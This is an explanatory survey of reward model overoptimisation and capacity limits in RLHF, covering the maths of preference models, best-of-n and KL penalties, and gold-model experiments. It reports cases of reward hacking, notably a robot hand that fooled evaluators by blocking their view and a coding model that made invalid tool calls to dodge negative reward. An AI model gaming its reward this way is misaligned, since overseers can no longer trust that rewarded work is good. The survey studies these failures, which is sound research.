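# Reward model overoptimisation and capacity limits in learning from human feedback

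## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks such as summarising a text or giving advice, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. However, the reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimises the score far enough, the answers can stop improving, or get worse, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, and it is one reason to ask whether RLHF has a capacity limit, a level of quality beyond which more feedback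 of the same kind cannot improve the answers.

The idea of inferring what people want from what they choose comes from economics (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the version in use today in a 2017 paper, which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI later applied it to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions. Later experiments on overoptimisation reuse parts of InstructGPT.

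### The pipeline

Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of internet text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write demonstrations of good answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a "policy" and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, meaning the policy before anyone optimises it against a reward.

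For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine sampled answers. Ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. But comparisons from one ranking are closely correlated, and when the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this. The number of comparisons in a dataset, M, can thus overstate how much independent evidence the dataset holds.

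To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and had it output a single number for each prompt and answer. They used a model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human preferences reached the policy at this stage only through the reward model. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model were between answers from models that had only imitated demonstrations, with a smaller share from policies already under optimisation. The reward model therefore had little training on the kind of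 answer that heavy optimisation produces.

The method worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

### From choices to scores

A labeller supplies a choice and the reward model supplies a number. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function σ:

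P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Gaps add, so if A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the prediction for A over C is also about 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A, so each extra point multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7.

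Labeller agreement gives a rough sense of the scale. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and each labeller chose independently, that rate would need a gap of about 1.6. A gap of 1 means that each labeller picks A with probability 0.73, but two such labellers agree only about 61% of the time, because either may pick B. In real data the gap varies, since some pairs are obvious and others are close to a coin toss.

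Training fits the scores to the choices by minimising the logistic loss. For one comparison, with winner w and loser l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

and the training procedure averages it over the dataset. Suppose the reward model puts one answer 1 point above another. If the labeller chose the higher-scored answer, the loss is 0.31; if the labeller chose the other, it is 1.31. A model with no opinion, and so a gap of zero, pays 0.69 either way. The pressure to widen a gap is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and close to nothing at 5. A comparison whose outcome the reward model already predicts with confidence teaches it very little.

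The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

### Optimising against the score

Once a reward model exists, its score becomes the target. The score under optimisation is the proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality that people actually care about. Maximising it without restraint would carry the policy far from the answers on which the reward model trained, so developers measure how far the policy has moved and charge for the distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref:

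KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a policy never gives the answers that make up 90% of the reference policy's probability, and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Each remaining answer becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

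Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of movement. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) set out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, an answer that scores 1 point above another gains a factor of 2.7 on it. With β = 0.1 the same point is worth a factor of about 22,000, and small errors in the reward model become decisive.

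Reinforcement learning is one way to apply this pressure. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler one: draw n answers from the reference policy, score them all, and keep the highest. It leaves the model's parameters alone and costs n answers for every one delivered. It still defines a new policy, since high-scoring answers come out more often than before, and there is a standard formula for how far that policy has moved, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote:

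KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assigns each answer a percentile u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by that factor. Averaged over best-of-n answers, the logarithm of the factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

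For n = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 about 10. Drawing sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, so moving far from the reference policy with best-of-n requires a very large number of samples.

The formula for best-of-n's divergence is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved after many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer. At n = 1,000, the error is certain to be below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about 5 in a billion. Paragraph-long answers will usually meet that condition,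 but yes-or-no answers never will. The formula is probably good enough for the open-ended prompts in most overoptimisation experiments.

Comparisons of best-of-n and PPO by KL divergence need caution, because the same divergence can represent different amounts of optimisation in each. When Stiennon and colleagues matched best-of-n and PPO policies on average reward, labellers judged them similar in quality, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. Some of the divergence under reinforcement learning evidently comes from changes that do not affect the reward.

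*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express an answer's reward as β times the log ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, plus a term common to all answers to that prompt. The common term cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability, so developers can fit the policy with the same logistic loss.

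DPO has become a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Post-training for models that reason at length has shifted towards rewards that a program can check, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known one or running code against a test suite. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these rewards as the dominant approach for such models. Learned rewards remain important where no program can judge whether an answer is good. Developers have begun to use written rubrics there too, but a rubric still needs a judge to apply it, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes rubric scores as proxy objectives.

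### Gold reward models

To find out when optimisation stops helping, a researcher has to measure the true quality of the answers at many points along the way. This is very expensive with human judges. A preference rate based on 1,000 judgements has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and the effects of interest are often small, so a single curve of quality against optimisation could take tens of thousands of judgements. A study of how that curve depends on model size or data needs dozens of them.

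Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on human comparisons, and treated its score as the true reward, called the gold reward. This gold model scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the researchers marked the higher-scored answer in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The policy never trains on the gold reward directly, so a growing gap between proxy and gold scores shows how far optimisation is exploiting the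 proxy's errors.

This design makes true quality easy to measure at any point, and most of the quantitative evidence on overoptimisation depends on it or a close variant. Its simplifications also affect how far the results carry over to human feedback. Human labellers who behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts choose the worse answer about 27% of the time when the answers' scores differ by 1, whereas the synthetic labels contain no such noise. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random, but saw noisier results and kept the deterministic rule. They also warned that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Their gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and if they also share errors, the gold model may overrate the same answers as the proxy, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

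The most serious omission in experiments that use a gold model in place of human labellers is the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that their labellers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the users meant. Stiennon and colleagues took a warning from an earlier summarisation project, in which labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback on two-dimensional images. It learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight to the object, because from their angle that looked the same as reaching for it. A gold model cannot reveal this kind of error because its scores are correct by definition, so an answer that merely looks good to a labeller counts as a good answer.

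## What a capacity limit would be

RLHF has a capacity limit only if the peak performance of its policies stops rising as reward models learn from more comparisons. Overoptimisation alone does not show this, because a policy that gets worse after too much optimisation against one reward model may still reach a higher peak against another that learned from more comparisons.

Suppose a company runs a service that answers customers' questions about bills and refunds. The service sometimes shows a customer two answers and records which one the customer prefers. It collects ten thousand of these ratings a month at first, and eventually ten million. The company trains a reward model on the ratings and optimises the policy that writes the answers against that model. Can the answers keep improving as the number of ratings grows, and if not, what stops them?

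Let Q(M, K) be the true quality of the policy's answers when the company has M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats from the reference policy. For each M, some amount of movement gives the best result:

Q*(M) = max over K of Q(M, K)

A capacity limit is a level L that Q*(M) never exceeds, however large M becomes, and that is below what the same policy could reach if training rewarded true quality directly. Without the second condition, every service would have a limit, because no answer can be better than the best possible one. The kind of feedback also has to stay fixed, so the same sort of customers must answer the same question with the same information on the screen. The company would change the kind of feedback if it started paying refund specialists to compare answers.

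### Ceiling, slow growth and decline

A capacity limit would appear as a ceiling in a plot of Q* against M. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives such a limit from a bound on the information that human feedback can carry, and concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

Growth can also keep slowing without ever stopping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain over the reference policy rises roughly with the square root of log M. Under that law, the help service's thousandfold growth would increase the gain by about 32%, and a further thousandfold by about 20%. A company that pays for ratings might mistake this slowing for a ceiling, but it can tell the two apart by checking how much each tenfold increase in M adds. Under the square-root law, the three steps from ten thousand to ten million add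 about 12%, 11% and 10% of the original gain. Near a ceiling, the steps would shrink towards zero. The company also has to adjust K as the data grows, because under the same law growth eventually stops if K is fixed and resumes when K is increased.

More data can even make a policy worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected training data was raised from 10% to 20% or 50%. Those data were for training the policy and were not comparisons, but something similar could happen to the help service if its newer customers rate carelessly. Such a decline is not a capacity limit, because the company could restore the old quality by discarding the extra ratings. It also differs from overoptimisation, where quality falls as K grows while M stays the same.

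### Four places where a limit could lie

A limit could lie in the customers' judgements, the reward model, the optimisation of the policy, or the time it takes to use ratings in training. The company can look for each by changing one thing at a time and having specialists grade the results. Grades from ordinary customers would not be enough, because customers who overlook a mistake when rating answers will overlook it again when evaluating the finished policy.

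Customers can only report differences they notice. Suppose two answers read equally well, but one gives the wrong deadline for claiming a refund. Customers who don't know the deadline will split about evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model will score the answers as nearly equal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close", where the answers really are about equally good. The ratings look the same in both cases, so a larger reward model or more ratings won't distinguish them, but showing customers the refund rules next to the answers might. If the judgement is the binding limit, quality improves with better judgements but not with more ratings or a larger reward model. When customers faintly notice the difference, more ratings do help, but in Xing's model, halving the attention behind each rating roughly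 quadruples the number needed.

The reward model may be too small to represent distinctions that customers do make. If so, a larger reward model trained on the same ratings will produce a better policy, and extra ratings will stop helping at the original size. The company needs to see both signs, because a larger model often learns more from a small dataset too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the effect of size using judges, which are reward models that read two stories and name the better one. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same set of about 21,800 story pairs, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, and then used each judge to train policies. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter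 policy. But the team did not vary the number of pairs, so either a shortage of capacity or a shortage of data could explain the result.

If optimisation is the binding limit, true quality rises with K, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. One of Raychev and colleagues' policies followed this path during training. Its gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (a scale based on wins and losses, as in chess) and had dropped to 501 by step 460. A peak shows that the reward model is wrong about the answers the policy has moved towards, but not why. Hidden differences, a small reward model and old ratings could all produce one. The company should therefore also try a different way of optimising against the same reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Best-of-n sampling with the reward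 model improved results far more than PPO training against it, so the reward model could evidently identify better answers than PPO taught the policy to give.

Ratings also become outdated. If the help service retrains every three months, many of its ratings will be of answers that the current policy no longer gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that researchers call data on-policy when it comes from the model being trained, but use the term more loosely for preference data, where it covers the current family of models. If the pipeline is the limit, the same number of ratings will help more when customers rate the current policy's answers than when they rate older ones.

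Researchers at Anthropic ran that test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy with about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. For a second policy, they used a dataset of the same size made up of one third original comparisons, one third comparisons of answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and one third comparisons of answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The newer answers were also better, so the benefit may have come from comparing good answers and not from their being new. The benefit may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative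 writing.

The binding limit can change as developers improve the system. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling, retraining and optimisation with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvements began to level off after three. This may be because fresh labels removed one pipeline limit and exposed another.

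The binding limit can also differ between tasks. Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. In one set of PPO runs, the policy's average benchmark score rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. The larger model also gave consistently better results on reasoning tasks, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, the team's test of general chat. The researchers suspected that the larger model had fitted noise in the human preferences. If they were right, the reward model's size limited performance on reasoning tasks, whereas the limit on chat was the quality of the human judgements.

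### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues had earlier tried to separate the limits that developers can remove from those they cannot, sorting 23 problems with RLHF into 13 tractable and 10 fundamental ones. A problem counts as fundamental if fully overcoming it would take a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF", though better practice may reduce it. They called the distinction soft and several of their cases marginal.

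Their division of problems into tractable and fundamental does not line up neatly with the stages of training. They classed mistakes that people make for lack of time or care as tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them. They classed people's inability to evaluate very difficult tasks as fundamental, because human cognitive capacity is limited. They also classed as fundamental the tendency of reward models to generalise badly from correct labels, and the exploitation of the resulting errors. They regarded stale labels as tractable, since developers can collect fresh ones as the policy changes, but the timing is difficult. Replacing labels too often wastes information in the old ones, and waiting too long lets the policy move to answers on which the reward model is unreliable.

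A fundamental problem in this sense need not be a capacity limit. Casper and colleagues call bad generalisation fundamental partly because no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of answers. That is true at every M, but the error could keep shrinking as M grows, and quality would then have no ceiling below the best the policy could reach. Conversely, slow retraining is a tractable problem, but it could still hold back the help service until the company fixes it.

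### The argument for a limit

The argument that RLHF has a capacity limit that better reward modelling cannot remove has four premises:

1. Feedback can grow faster than a model can integrate it.
2. A reward model extracts only a bounded amount of information from that feedback.
3. Past that bound, extra feedback does not reduce the reward model's error on the answers that optimisation reaches.
4. Optimisation exploits the error that remains.

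Rapid growth in feedback is realistic. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described increases of 10 to 100 times in the volume of text its models process (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). But premise 1 is also about how fast a model can absorb the feedback. Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a new version in about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Its engineers expect older data to increase the risk of overoptimisation. Premise 1 would be false for the help service if the company running it could use ten million ratings a month as promptly as ten thousand, without a larger share going unused or out of date.

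Any reward model has a finite number of parameters, so there must be a limit to what it can extract. The limit matters only if real datasets come near it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that it matters a great deal. Under their "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", training compresses many human aims into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. If the error of a fixed-size reward model kept falling from ten thousand ratings to ten million without levelling off, that would be evidence against premise 2 as a claim about practice.

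Premise 3 is about the reward model's error on answers from the optimised policy. The model's average accuracy could stall while new ratings correct exactly the mistakes that the policy has begun to exploit. Accuracy could also improve on ordinary answers but stay poor on the unusual ones that optimisation favours. Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how good a policy it trains. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the test set, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The help service would therefore have to test its reward model on answers from the optimised policy. If the error on those answers kept falling as ratings accumulated, premise 3 would be false.

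Cursor also encountered the kind of exploitation that premise 4 describes. Composer works by making tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command, and the training process discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. To refute premise 4, the help service would need to optimise hard against a reward model with known errors and find that true quality did not fall. That could happen if the errors were scattered at random, or if the policy never produced the answers they affect.

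The four premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because they could hold for each reward model while the bound rises with the model's size. The help service could then train a larger reward model whenever its ratings stopped helping, so better reward modelling would remove the limit. The conclusion follows only if the bound applies to every reward model the company could train on the same ratings. It would if customers never noticed the differences that matter, or if ratings went out of date before any reward model could use them.

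## How true quality rises and falls under optimisation

The capacity limit is how high true quality can rise before overoptimisation sets in. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of where this peak lies and what raises it.

Their policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They scaled the gold scores so that the reference policy's answers averaged zero and the standard deviation was one. A gain of 1 therefore means that the average score rose by one standard deviation.

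### Two fitted laws

The laws use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small movements the divergence grows with the square of the movement, so its square root behaves like a distance. The gain in gold reward, R, was close to

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers that the team fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

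Aouad and colleagues later proved a bound that helps to explain why the early gains follow d. If the quality of the reference policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats from the reference gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even a perfect reward model could therefore raise quality by at most about 1.41σd.

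Gao and colleagues found both laws by trial and error, not from theory. They chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well from the early part of a run to the later part, but they had not chosen its formula before seeing the later results. This law can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

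### Where the peaks lie

Each peak is the point where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·exp(α/β − 1).

Best-of-n loses its entire gain in true quality at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at its peak and four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at e times the distance at its own peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so its decline is more gradual.

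As an example, we can use invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |

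Reinforcement learning peaks much later, at about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48. In this example, a developer who uses best-of-n is fairly safe from severe overoptimisation, because going from 1,400 samples per prompt to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 0.09, and losing the whole gain would take 200 billion. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, because each training step moves the policy further for about the same amount of compute.

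The two peaks also respond differently to a better reward model. If β falls by 10%, to 0.18, the best-of-n peak rises by 11%, to 1.39. The reinforcement learning peak rises by 26%, to 1.86, and moves out to 106 nats, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Small errors in the fitted coefficients therefore produce large errors in the predicted peak.

### Reading the curves

In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

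A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training runs on Pythia, a family of open research models, in which the objective rewarded varied output instead of penalising distance from the reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not collapse.

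The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the top answer described a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so it is also an imperfect measure of true quality.

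In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that the expected true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise steadily, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that only answers in the top half of the proxy's ranking are good, and that those between the top 1% and the top 0.001% are bad. A single answer is then good 49% of the time, the best of 5 is good 92% of the time, the best of 1,000 about 1% of the time, and the best of 10 million almost always. Quality therefore rises, falls and rises again. Averaging over many prompts probably smooths out most such bands, so it is reasonable to expect a single peak, but this is an empirical regularity and not a certainty.

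### What raises the peak

With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while β fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Larger reward models therefore did little to speed up the early gains. They mainly postponed the decline, so the policy could improve over a greater distance. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The trend in β held across the thousandfold range of sizes, but it can't continue forever because β would eventually reach zero.

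More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the team found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted held-out labels barely better than chance, and optimising against them hardly raised the gold reward. Above that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

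The larger reward models did not pass the threshold much sooner than the small ones. Gao and colleagues noted that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be an artefact of the set-up. Aouad and colleagues later trained newer reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. One smooth curve fitted the peak rewards over the whole range, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely and suggests that the earlier caution was justified.

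A small dataset also means few training steps, so the reward models might have just needed more training. To check, Gao and colleagues trained reward models with one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over the small dataset, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over the large dataset. The gold reward after optimisation also improved a great deal with new data but did not change with repeated passes.

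This is evidence about capacity because it shows that the reward models lacked information, not training time. However, the team deliberately chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, so the test does not show whether repetition would help a reward model with 90,000 comparisons, or whether new comparisons would still help one with millions.

The team also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data, and found weak evidence for this. If this is true, a developer short of feedback can compensate with a larger reward model. But Raychev and colleagues trained story judges and found that the more accurate ones often produced worse policies, which is a reason for doubt.

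Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger policy found the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They got similar results with a much larger reward model. Still, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

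The KL penalty, though popular, did not change the policy's gold reward at a given divergence. It made the policy stop diverging earlier, an effect like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the researchers left it out of their other reinforcement learning runs. They warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

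The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes the more favourable view that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. A recent test supports Gao and colleagues. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and none prevented the decline. A penalty can help a developer avoid overshooting the peak, but there is little evidence that it raises the peak.

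### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the policy no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still peaks and then falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss respectively.

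For each combination, they used seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which gave policies with a range of KL divergences from it. (DPO's penalty strength is also written β, but it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' laws.) GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, and they used the policy's win rate in place of the gold reward.

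With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Many of the policies under the loosest restraint did best after only 25% of the training data and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The policy also moves further from the reference policy as it trains, so the decline may come from that movement and not from the additional data. Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether a larger dataset would raise the peak win rate.

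Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so the experiment was probably too small to show which law is right.

The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made no difference, because a policy trained with DPO also serves as the reward model, with its probabilities defining the scores. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delayed the decline.

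Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the comparisons not determining how likely untested answers should be. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at first, and that the dataset holds two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives A and B half the time each, but also of one that almost always gives C, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so there are many ways for probability to shift to untested ones. When the researchers trained small networks on a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that were not in the data.

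DPO's loss restrains the policy from moving away from its starting point, but the restraint weakens once the policy has moved away. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands the loss around the starting point and finds a term that penalises squared changes in the log-probability ratios. This term would act like a KL penalty if the compared answers came from the current policy. In DPO they come from a fixed dataset, so the term misses most of what the policy does after it has moved away. In a toy problem with four actions, the term could even work against the KL penalty when the restraint was weak.

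Some researchers think this should not count as reward overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO has a different problem, closer to overfitting, because no reward model scores new answers from the policy. In that paper's experiments, DPO did better than PPO, whose performance suffered badly because it exploited its reward model.

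The objection is fair about the mechanism. But true quality still peaks and then falls without a reward model, and this is what matters for the question of capacity. A finite set of comparisons leaves most answers unjudged, and training can drift towards those answers with or without a reward model.

### Human labels and newer models

The lack of noise in Gao and colleagues' synthetic labels probably doesn't explain how the peak reward grew with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them, and the peak still grew in much the same way.

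The textbook also describes evidence from human labels. Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model, and used the second to check it. The two models' scores diverged as training went on. This design needs no gold model, but both halves reflect the same labellers, so it cannot detect answers that mislead the labellers.

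The same rise and fall appears with newer models. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges.

When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, every policy ended up overoptimised. Most reached the highest possible score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models did in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

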